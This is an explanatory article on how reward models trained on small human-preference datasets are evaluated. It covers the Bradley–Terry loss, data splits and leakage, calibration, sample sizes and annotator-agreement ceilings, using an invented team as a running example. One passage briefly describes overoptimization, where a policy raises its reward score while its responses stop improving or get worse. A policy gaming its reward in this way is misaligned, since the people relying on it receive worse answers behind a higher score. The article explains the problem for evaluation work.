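# Evaluating reward models trained on small preference datasets: what agreement with human judgements shows about response quality and alignment

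## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and three claims made for it

A reward model, sometimes called a preference model, is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers of AI assistants train reward models on human judgements about which of two responses is better. They then use the scores to pick responses, filter training data and train the assistant. This method is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question.

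The best-known early recipe produced InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model on roughly 10,000 example answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons of responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally optimized the language model against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. Many teams have far fewer comparisons, and they must hold some back to test the reward model. How much a good test result shows depends on how much of the reward model's behavior the training can determine.

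### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) typically asked annotators to pick the more helpful and honest response. Some interfaces offer a graded scale from "much better" to "slightly better", though Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced the grades to a two-way choice before training.

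A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, a network trained on a large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Developers add a small linear layer, called the head, that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number. They then train the head, and usually the network as well.

To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the strength is written as an exponential, p = exp(r), the same formula becomes

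P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where r is the score. The sigmoid function turns any difference, positive or negative, into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss for one comparison is

log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good)),

where "good" marks the response that the annotator chose. This quantity is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so minimizing its average is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences.

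For example, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in a refrigerator, and the reward model scores response A at 1.3 and response B at 0.5. The difference is 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, so the model predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 69%. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.37. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.17. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be log 2, or 0.69, whichever response the annotator chose.

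The slope of the loss determines how much a training step changes the gap between the two scores. When the annotator picks A, the step widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and when the annotator picks B, it narrows the gap in proportion to 0.69. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points, the slope is only 0.05. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs that it ranks wrongly or cannot separate. With noisy labels, some of those are pairs that the annotator mislabelled.

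Developers use the Bradley–Terry formula, which is an approximation, because it yields a simple loss. It places responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also gives the same 69% whether every annotator leans mildly towards A or 69% of annotators are sure A is better and the rest are sure B is. Zhao points out that labels reflect ambiguity, fatigue and disagreement about values as well as the merits of the responses, and that the formula combines all of these into one number.

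### Why a raw score has no absolute meaning

If 10 is added to both scores in the example, they become 11.3 and 10.5. The difference is still 0.8, so the predicted probability and the loss don't change. Zhao proves that, for any function c(x) of the prompt x alone, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical preference probabilities, because c(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. This constant may differ between prompts, so the comparisons do not determine whether a response with a score of 1.3 is better than a response to another prompt with a score of −2. They also do not set a score above which a response is acceptable, since one response in a pair is preferred even if both are wrong.

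In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used scores to select responses across prompts and found a less clear-cut result in practice. For each of six reward models, they took each response's score and subtracted the model's average score on a separate set of reference responses to the same prompt, which leaves rankings within a prompt unchanged. The test data came from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rate the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Keeping the 30 percent of responses with the highest raw scores gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. Selecting by the adjusted scores instead lowered the average by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

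Three of the six models were trained on pairwise preferences, and these lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. So in those models, the offsets that the Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain carried some information about quality. The loss does not guarantee that they will, and a test that only compares responses to the same prompt cannot detect whether they do.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained their own models, with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. Among the larger models, the version without the target ranked more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower. Which version is better therefore depends on whether it has to rank responses to the same prompt or select responses across prompts.

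Two of those uses are common in the literature, and both involve the policy, the language model that produces the responses. In best-of-n selection, the policy produces n responses to one prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The developer compares only scores for the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant doesn't affect which response is kept.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, because strong optimization can raise the score while the responses stop improving or get worse. This failure is called overoptimization.

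### What counts as a small preference dataset

Here, a preference dataset is small if it holds between a few hundred and about ten thousand comparisons. Askell and colleagues tested their models after training on 500 and on 5,000 pairs. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had 6,667 training pairs from HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer, after dropping ties. By contrast, the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, uses about a million preference pairs, according to Lambert.

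Cost is one reason preference datasets are small. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 and says that buyers must book annotators for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. Cheaper labels are not always good enough. When Askell and colleagues had crowd workers make about 6,000 comparisons between assistants of different sizes, the ratings rose steadily up to 13 billion parameters but barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. They attributed this to the workers' training and incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two models were equally capable. Comparing strong models may therefore require experts, who label fewer pairs.

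New domains start without any comparisons. A developer who wants to model one user's preferences can rarely get more than a few hundred comparisons from that user. Datasets can also be small because older comparisons become less useful. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a team that replaces its assistant may have to start collecting again even if it has a large archive.

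Pretraining makes it possible to learn from so little data. A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, so 1,500 of them carry less than 200 bytes. The network must already represent whatever separates a good answer from a poor one, and the comparisons mainly select which of its existing distinctions to use. Askell and colleagues added an intermediate stage of training on millions of pairs built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits, which improved accuracy after fine-tuning on 500 or 5,000 pairs. A handful of labels may be enough to pick out the right distinction, but they may instead pick out another that coincides with it in the sample, such as length or a confident tone.

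### An invented team with 2,000 comparisons

A running example will help to keep the quantities apart. The team and all its figures are invented.

The team has built a new assistant to replace an old one and has collected 2,000 comparisons between them. In each, an annotator saw both assistants' answers to the same prompt and chose the better one. The team trains a reward model on 1,500 comparisons and keeps the other 500 for testing, with no prompt appearing in both sets.

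| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for training | 1,500 |
| Comparisons for testing, on separate prompts | 500 |
| Held-out accuracy (share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score) | 68%, or 340 of 500 |
| Test pairs that two annotators labelled | 200 |
| Agreement rate (share of those pairs in which both annotators chose the same answer) | 74%, or 148 of 200 |
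| Test pairs in which people preferred the new assistant | two thirds, or about 333 of 500 |

A figure of 68% is realistic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models on HelpSteer2's 6,667 pairs using different versions of a rating target, and the larger models ranked between 65% and 68% of pairs correctly.

### Three claims about the same model

Suppose the team reports that its reward model works. The report could mean any of three things.

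It could mean that the model agrees with labels of this kind, which is the agreement claim. That is, given new prompts from the same source, answers from the same two assistants, and annotators from the same pool with the same instructions, the model will usually score the annotators' choice higher. The 68% is direct evidence for this claim, but only under these conditions, because the test didn't involve a different assistant, other annotators or a new sort of prompt.

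Agreement with human judgements could mean that the model measures response quality, with better answers getting higher scores. This quality claim is stronger, because whether an answer is accurate, complete and responsive does not depend on which annotator read it. Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only preferred to the alternative shown. Annotators also make mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an annotator may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A reward model that learns to do the same gains accuracy on the test set.

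Agreement with human judgements could also mean that the model tracks what people want the system to do, which is the alignment claim. Askell and colleagues call an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and they concede that the three can conflict. If a user asks how to build a bomb, clear and accurate instructions are a high-quality answer, but not what the public or the developer wants from the system. Askell and colleagues think those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. A reward model's label predictions do not determine how alignment should be defined.

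In a milder case from Zhao, an annotator compares two answers to a medical question and picks the cautious one, which states its uncertainty, over a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not show how much the annotator valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers the same person would choose. Many scoring rules fit the choice but give different scores to responses that the dataset does not cover, and a dataset of 1,500 comparisons leaves many responses uncovered.

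### What each claim needs as evidence

Social scientists have long asked whether an instrument measures the thing it is named for. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems against attacks, defines measurement validity as the extent to which a procedure "measures what it purports to measure". Researchers call an abstract thing, like intelligence or trust, a construct, and the validity of a measure of it construct validity. In the classic article on the subject, published in 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that because nobody can observe a construct directly, researchers have to validate a measure through what *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarizes as a network of expectations. Researchers use theory to predict what the measure should correlate with, what it should stay distinct from, and how stable it should be across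 settings.

Response quality is a construct in this sense, and a reward model is a proposed instrument for measuring it. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models do the same task as the automatic metrics researchers use to evaluate AI systems. He also argues that the two research communities repeat each other's mistakes because they rarely interact. If he is right, the standards for evaluating metrics also apply to reward models.

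However, the annotators' choices are themselves a measurement of quality, and the reward model learns to reproduce those choices. Held-out accuracy measures how often the model agrees with the annotators. It does not test how well their choices reflect quality, and a larger test set would only make the estimate of agreement more precise.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) say the usual procedure assumes that each annotator has a preference about the responses, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. They find this plausible when one response is clearly better, but doubt it for value-laden or unfamiliar questions. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. An annotator who keeps to one of these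 readings will look reliable on a repeat test, so consistency alone cannot show that annotators are judging different things.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A label can therefore depend heavily on which annotators are included, although the flips do not show which verdicts were right.

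Part of the remedy is to define a good answer before any training. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels: a background concept, a systematized concept, the instruments, and the individual measurements. In the running example, the background concept is "a good answer". A systematized version would state, for instance, that accuracy outranks completeness and that length alone counts for nothing. Wallach and colleagues find that machine-learning practitioners tend to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. If the invented team tells annotators only to "choose the better answer", it has skipped the systematized concept, and each annotator has to supply the missing definition.

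The agreement claim needs the simplest evidence. Testing it requires enough fresh labels from the same process and an estimate of how much annotators agree with each other, but no theory of response quality.

To support the quality claim, the team needs a measure of quality that does not come from the same labels. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces two requirements to Cronbach and Meehl. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree, so the reward model's scores should rise with the results of expert fact-checks, or with test results when the answer is a program. Discriminant validity means that a measure does not track properties other than the one it is meant to measure, so scores should not simply rise with response length.

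*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the measure covers only part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, something outside the construct affects the score, and the paper's examples are superficial fluency and verbosity. A reward model can have both problems at once if it gives higher scores to clear prose but does not lower them for false statements.

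Some methodologists think correlations of this sort are too weak. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) sets a stricter requirement, that the attribute must exist and that variation in it must cause the variation in scores. This is hard to meet for a construct as loose as quality, and if "helpful" names several different things, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores. But the requirement also suggests a more practical test than correlation does. A team can change one property of a response, for example by inserting a factual error while keeping the style the same, and see whether the score falls. *The Measurement Revolution?* acknowledges a further difficulty with correlation, which is that when a measure fails to correlate as expected, the theory behind the expectation may be wrong rather than the measure.

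The alignment claim requires evidence about coverage and consequences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges of other models' output, includes both in a list of validity types from the researchers Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach. Content validity requires a measure to cover every relevant aspect of the construct. If none of the invented team's 2,000 prompts asks for something dangerous, the comparisons contain no direct evidence about refusals. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the measure. For a reward model, this means how a policy behaves after someone has selected or trained it with that model, which a set of answers from two existing assistants doesn't show.

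Researchers often skip this work even for well-funded public tests. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Of the articles that defined what they were measuring, nearly half used a contested definition. One of the review's examples is harmlessness, a frequent target of alignment benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review did not cover reward models, but a team testing one on 500 pairs has more reason than most to report its uncertainty, because at that size sampling error alone can move held-out accuracy by several percentage points.

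## Testing against held-out human judgements

The invented team's reward model agreed with the annotators on 68% of the 500 held-out pairs. The meaning of this figure depends on how the team separated the test pairs from the training pairs, how it scored the predictions, how many pairs it tested, and how often its annotators agreed with each other.

### Separating the test data from the training data

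Preference data is usually split by prompt, so that all comparisons of responses to one prompt go into either the training set or the test set. If a team splits the comparisons at random instead, the same response can appear in both sets, and the model can rank a test pair correctly just because that response was preferred in training. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes a related problem during training. OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. When OpenAI shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because the comparisons from each prompt were so similar. Processing each prompt's comparisons together fixed the problem.

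Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, trained a reward model on scientists' ratings of hypotheses that language models had proposed. They turned ratings into pairs for a 5,000-pair test set and left out any pair whose order already followed from other pairs. For example, if a scientist rated hypothesis 1 above 2 and 2 above 3, the pair of 1 and 3 would add no new information.

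Splitting by prompt does not help if many prompts are nearly identical. In the running example, suppose 50 of the 500 test prompts are rewordings of training prompts. If the model ranks the responses correctly for 95% of those prompts and 65% of the other 450, the team reports 68% accuracy, three points above the model's accuracy on new prompts.

Deleting exact copies can leave near-duplicates behind. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes searches for shared eight-word sequences that found overlap between UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions of a question can remain after exact copies are deleted. A team can catch some of these by converting each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers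 that represents its meaning, and measuring how similar the embeddings are.

Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, collected human judgements about how AI agents handle private information. They dropped scenarios whose embeddings were too similar to another scenario's (above 0.95) and kept at most one response pair per scenario. Another precaution is to split by the source of the prompts, since one user often sends many similar requests. When OpenAI evaluated the InstructGPT policies, it took test prompts only from customers whose prompts it had not used in training.

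Holding out comparisons for testing does not prevent leakage if the base model already saw them in pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some pretrained models, when shown a few items from a public test, can write out other items along with their answers. This risk applies mainly to teams that test their reward model on a public dataset rather than on freshly collected comparisons.

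Splitting the data by annotator tests whether the model has learned something that other annotators share or only the habits of the people who labelled its training data. OpenAI ran this test for InstructGPT in 2022. It divided its labellers into five groups, then trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, holding out each group once. The models predicted the preferences of held-out labellers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers in their training data.

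The drop of about three points suggests that most of what the models had learned applied to labellers outside the training groups. However, all five groups came from a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI had selected with a screening test, then trained and advised in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts were written by users rather than labellers, and the paper acknowledges that a labeller may misread what a user wanted. The experiment therefore shows that the reward models generalise to similar labellers, but it didn't test whether they generalise to users.

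Splitting the data by response model tests whether the reward model can judge responses from a policy that was absent from its training data. The invented team's test cannot show this, because every pair contains one answer from the old assistant and one from the new. People preferred the new assistant's answer in about 333 of the 500 test pairs, so a reward model that always chose the new assistant based on its style would still agree with them about 67% of the time. To check for this, the team could collect pairs from a third assistant, or pairs in which both answers come from the same assistant.

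A reward model's agreement with human judgements can vary widely depending on the source of the responses. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) quotes figures from an earlier study of reward models for summaries. A model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with labellers on 69.7% of pairs from a supervised policy of the same size, while the lowest accuracy in the study was 57.4%.

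A small dataset rarely has enough comparisons to make every split at once. If the invented team held out a fifth of its prompts and a fifth of its annotators, only 4% of its 2,000 comparisons, or 80, would have both a new prompt and a new annotator. It would have to discard another 640 that had only one or the other. Rotating the held-out groups, as OpenAI did, makes better use of the data because every comparison is used for testing once. The result applies to the training recipe rather than to any single model.

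The team also needs a separate development set for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Suppose it compares ten versions of the model on the 500 test pairs, and each has a true accuracy of 68%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 71% on average by luck. Related models make many of the same errors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but the best score is still biased upward.

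### Choosing what to measure

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives the usual formal definition of held-out accuracy, which counts a pair with equal scores as half correct. If annotators may also declare a tie, the team has to decide whether to drop those pairs, as Bao and colleagues did, or to treat a tie as a third possible answer. Accuracy with three possible answers is not comparable with accuracy with two, because random guessing gives an accuracy of a third rather than a half.

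Accuracy depends only on which response scored higher, so a model can get worse while its accuracy barely changes. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, in which researchers swapped the labels on a growing share of the training pairs. Swapping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. In a test of 500 pairs, that is four or five pairs, too few to notice. The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank much faster, and for one of the two models it had halved by the time 16% of the labels were wrong.

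Log loss, the training loss from the first section applied to test pairs, also takes into account the size of the gap between the two scores. A model that gives both responses the same score every time has a log loss of 0.69. A model that gives its choice a probability of 68% on every pair and is right 68% of the time has a log loss of 0.63. If another model makes the same choices but gives each a probability of 95%, its accuracy is the same but its log loss is 0.99, which is worse than that of the model that scores both responses equally.

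The Brier score also penalizes false confidence. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so it penalizes a single confident error less than log loss does. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) used it alongside accuracy in a simulation with five votes per pair. In a simulation, researchers know the true probability behind the votes, while a real team usually has only one or two labels per pair.

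The overconfident model in this example is poorly calibrated. A reward model is calibrated if, among the pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance, annotators choose that response about 70% of the time. To check this, the team groups its test pairs by the probability the model gives one response, then compares each group's average probability with the share of pairs in which annotators chose that response. With five groups of 100 pairs, each share has a margin of error of up to ten points, so a test set this small can reveal only large calibration errors.

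If the model is similarly overconfident on all pairs, the team can multiply every score by a constant below 1, fitted on the development set. This improves the log loss and leaves every ranking unchanged. It can't correct a model that is overconfident about close pairs and underconfident about clear ones. For that problem, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgements, such as "slightly better" and "much better", and found that these models made less confident predictions when the preference was subtle.

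An average also hides which pairs the model gets wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward model on 150 pairs from six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, but at only 0.57 on the 106 with several. The correlation was 0.73 on datasets that had supplied the model's training data and 0.38 on two others. The exact values are uncertain because each group has so few pairs, and the annotators were only guessing at a population's preferences. Still, the gap between datasets is large enough that one overall figure would be misleading.

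Teams should also break results down by annotator. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined algorithms that predict individual annotators' labels and found larger errors for annotators who often disagreed with the others. A reward model that gives each response a single score for everyone is even less able to fit these annotators. If a minority of users wants something different from an assistant, the model may predict their preferences worst while its average accuracy still looks good.

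### How many test pairs are enough

If the test pairs are independent, the 95% interval around an accuracy p on n pairs is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For the running example, p is 0.68.

| Test pairs | 95% interval around 68% |
|---|---|
| 100 | ± 9.1 points |
| 200 | ± 6.5 points |
| 500 | ± 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.9 points |
| 2,000 | ± 2.0 points |

The hypothetical team's model is therefore probably between 64% and 72% accurate on pairs of this kind. Halving the width of this interval takes four times as many pairs.

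How many pairs a team needs also depends on the question. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, worked out the number for comparisons between two AI models, where people see a response from each and pick one. Lee drops ties and writes δ for the winner's share of the judgements minus one half, so a model that people prefer 60% of the time has δ = 0.10. The number of judgements needed to detect such a preference is about

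n ≈ 2.63/δ².

This holds for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. The share of judgements that one model wins has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, and for 90% power, δ must be 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. Solving for n gives 3.24²/(4δ²), or about 2.63/δ².

In the running example people preferred the new assistant two thirds of the time, so δ is 0.167 and about 95 judgements would be enough to show that they prefer it. Showing that the reward model does better than chance would take about 80 pairs, because an accuracy of 68% means δ is 0.18. But if people preferred the new assistant only 55% of the time, the team would need more than 1,000 judgements.

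Small margins are common in Lee's figures, especially for code, but most of the model pairs have larger ones, although Lee states in the abstract that most comparisons in large human preference datasets have small margins. On Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on answers from anonymous models, 34 pairs of models had at least 200 judgements. Their median margin was 0.32, which takes only 26 judgements to detect, and 17.6% had a margin of 0.10 or less. That share was 20% on MT-Bench, a curated set of prompts, 14% for images and 41% for code.

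Lee argues that the Arena sample favours large margins, because clear differences attract more votes. A developer comparing two successive versions of one assistant will probably see a smaller margin than the median, so Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate δ before paying for more. In one of the paper's examples, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, which implies a full study of about 731 judgements. A pilot that small gives only a rough estimate, since its 95% interval for the winner's share runs from 42% to 70%. Lee also proves that when the signal is spread evenly over many types of prompt, no cleverer way of distributing judgements among them substantially reduces the number needed.

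The same formula shows how hard it is to compare two reward models. Only pairs that exactly one model gets right can show which is more accurate. Suppose these pairs make up 20% of the test set and one model is 3 percentage points more accurate overall. That model alone is right on 11.5% of all test pairs, and the other alone is right on 8.5%. The more accurate model is therefore right on 57.5% of the pairs that distinguish them, so δ is 0.075.

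The formula then gives 468 such pairs, which means about 2,300 test pairs in all. At 80% power, a more common standard, the constant is 1.96 instead of 2.63 and the total is about 1,700. If the team tested each model on its own set of pairs, it would need about 3,700 pairs for each. With its 500 pairs, the team could detect a gap of 5 to 6 points at the smallest with 80% power. Many of the changes a small team might try, such as a better loss or a cleaner dataset, probably produce smaller gains than that.

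In PrivacyAlign, Tamber and colleagues trained three generative reward models on 1,150 response pairs and tested them on 200 others. A generative reward model writes a verdict on two responses instead of scoring each separately. Here, the verdict could be a preference for either response or a tie. Before training, the models' accuracy was between 0.43 and 0.52. After training, it was 0.83 for the best model and 0.77 for the other two.

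The formula above gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 88% around 83%. The gain from training is far too large to be explained by chance. The best model's lead over the other two is less certain because it amounts to 12 pairs. If the best model and one of the others differed in correctness on 40 pairs, a 12-pair lead would mean that the best model was right on 26 of them and the other on 14. A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

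The interval does not account for two further reasons for caution. The 0.83 is the highest of three results, so it is probably somewhat too high. Tamber and colleagues also kept only response pairs where all three AI judges found a privacy leak in at least one response and a majority agreed on which was better. The test therefore contained fewer close calls, where a reward model is most likely to fail, than an agent would produce in use.

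### When test pairs are not independent

These calculations assume that the results for different pairs are independent. If the invented team had collected five pairs for each of 100 prompts, results for the same prompt would be correlated, because a model that handles a prompt badly tends to get several of its pairs wrong. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per prompt and ρ is this correlation. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the 500 pairs carry as much information as 278 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±4.1 to ±5.5 points.

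The team can use a bootstrap instead of estimating ρ. It draws prompts at random with replacement, takes all the pairs that belong to each, computes the accuracy, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval that allows for the clustering. When Lee corrected for clustering by prompt on Chatbot Arena, the standard errors barely changed, because few people there submit the same prompt.

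Annotators create clusters too, and these are usually larger. If ten annotators each label 50 of the test pairs, a correlation of 0.02 between results from the same annotator almost halves the effective size of the test set. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) observes that earlier methods for planning evaluations treated labels on different items as independent. A team that wants its result to apply to new annotators should therefore recruit more annotators rather than collect more labels from the same few.

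A second label on the same pair gives the team more information about that pair but adds no new prompt or response, so the 200 pairs with two labels in the running example do not count as 400 test pairs. The team should decide before the test whether to score the model against one label chosen at random, the majority label or the average vote, because each choice gives a different accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more pairs or on more labels for each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between models on seven datasets and found that fewer items with more labels can give more reproducible results, in some cases with as many as 100 labels per item. More pairs can be better for estimating plain accuracy. Suppose the invented team can afford 500 labels, each with the same chance of being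 wrong, at a rate worked out below. With one label on each of 500 pairs, it can estimate how often the model picks the truly better response to within about 6 percentage points, compared with about 8 for three labels on each of 167 pairs.

More pairs give a better estimate of accuracy, while repeated labels show how much annotators disagree and on which pairs. The team needs some repeated labels to judge whether 68% accuracy is good.

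### The accuracy ceiling

If annotators disagree about a pair, no model can match all of them, so the highest possible held-out accuracy is below 100%. Many researchers treat the annotators' agreement rate as this maximum. The hypothetical team's annotators agreed on 74% of pairs, so by that reasoning a model with 68% accuracy could improve by at most six percentage points.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two noisy annotators who followed the same underlying rule, trained a simple model on 1,000 of their labels and tested it on 100 items, repeating the simulation 100 times. The annotators matched each other with an average F1 score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.58, while the model matched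 them with 0.67. The result held in many variations, including some where the annotators followed different rules, but failed when the model lacked information that the annotators used.

When two annotators disagree, either may have made a mistake. A model that has learned the rule they are applying does not make such mistakes, so it agrees with a typical annotator more often than a second annotator would.

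To put a number on the ceiling, the team has to assume something about how the errors are distributed. The simplest assumption is equal noise, where every pair has a truly better response and each annotator picks it with the same probability r. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.74.

Solving this gives r = 0.846. A perfect model would match a label 84.6% of the time, and that is the ceiling. If the actual model picks the better response with probability a, it matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

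0.846a + 0.154(1 − a) = 0.68.

The solution is a = 0.76, so the model picks the truly better response in about 76% of pairs, and wrong labels lower the measured agreement to 68%. "Truly better" here means only the response annotators would choose if they made no mistakes, which may not be the higher-quality one.

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on scoring travel plans written by language models, applies the same correction to judgements with three possible answers. The annotators' agreement rate was 71.7%, and the correction raised the model's agreement with human judges from 60.3% to 68.9%.

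The equal-noise assumption is often unrealistic. Annotators may all agree that an answer with an invented citation is worse, but have no consistent preference between two good answers that differ in tone. In the extreme case, all annotators choose the same response on 48% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 52%. Two annotators then agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the others, which is 48% + 26% = 74%, as before. But the ceiling is now also 74%, because no model can expect to match more than half of the random choices. The model's 68% consists of 26 points from the random pairs and 42 points from the clear pairs, so it is right on 42/48, or 87.5%, of the clear pairs.

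These two cases are the limits. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the ceiling for any pattern of disagreement as the share of all possible annotators who would give an item its most popular label, averaged over items. If q is that share for one pair of responses, two annotators agree on the pair with probability q² + (1 − q)². With d = 2q − 1, which lies between 0 and 1, the agreement rate is ½ + ½ × (average of d²) and the ceiling is ½ + ½ × (average of d).

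Since d² is never larger than d, the ceiling is never below the agreement rate. For a given average of d², the average of d is largest when all pairs have the same d, which is the equal-noise case. An agreement rate of 74% is therefore consistent with any ceiling from 74% to 84.6%.

For InstructGPT, whose training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, the same calculation puts the highest agreement a model could reach between 72.6% and 83.6%. The reward models agreed with the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, which could be almost the maximum or more than ten points below it.

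Sampling error widens the range further. The hypothetical team measured its human agreement rate on 200 pairs, so the 95% interval runs from about 68% to 80%. Under equal noise, the ceiling could then be from 80% to 89%, and the model's true accuracy from 73% to 80%. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the model's own measured agreement of 68%.

The agreement rate must also come from the same kind of pairs as the test. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that experts agreed substantially more on comparisons of three clearly different systems than on comparisons of six, several of which were close in quality. Bao and colleagues compared their reward models' accuracy of 62% to 69% with an agreement rate of 61% between peer reviewers. But those reviewers judged conference submissions, so their agreement rate does not give a ceiling for a model that judges hypotheses.

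### Telling the two cases apart

If all pairs are equally noisy, the model could gain more than 16 points, and more training data or a larger network might help. If half of the pairs are coin tosses, it could gain only 6, and the team would do better to give annotators clearer instructions or collect pairs whose responses differ more.

Even with a third label on each response pair, the votes alone cannot show the pattern of noise. Three votes between two responses are either unanimous, so all three pairs of annotators agree, or split two to one, so only one pair of annotators agrees. An agreement rate of 74% therefore means that 61% of response pairs get unanimous votes, whatever the pattern of noise. *TripScore* checked its equal-noise assumption by predicting how often all three annotators would agree. That check is somewhat informative when there are three possible answers, but it would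 always succeed with two.

The third label becomes useful when combined with the model's predictions. If half of the pairs are coin tosses, every pair with a two-to-one vote is one of them, and the model will match the majority on only half of these split votes. If all pairs are equally noisy and the model is no worse on split votes than on other pairs, it will match the majority on 68% of them. With three labels on each of 200 pairs, the team can expect about 78 split votes, enough to detect this 18-point gap in most cases.

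A fourth label separates the cases without using the model at all.

| Result | Equal noise | 48% clear, 52% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels: unanimous | 61% | 61% |
| Three labels: model matches a two-to-one majority | 68% | 50% |
| Four labels: unanimous | 51% | 54.5% |
| Four labels: three to one | 38.5% | 26% |
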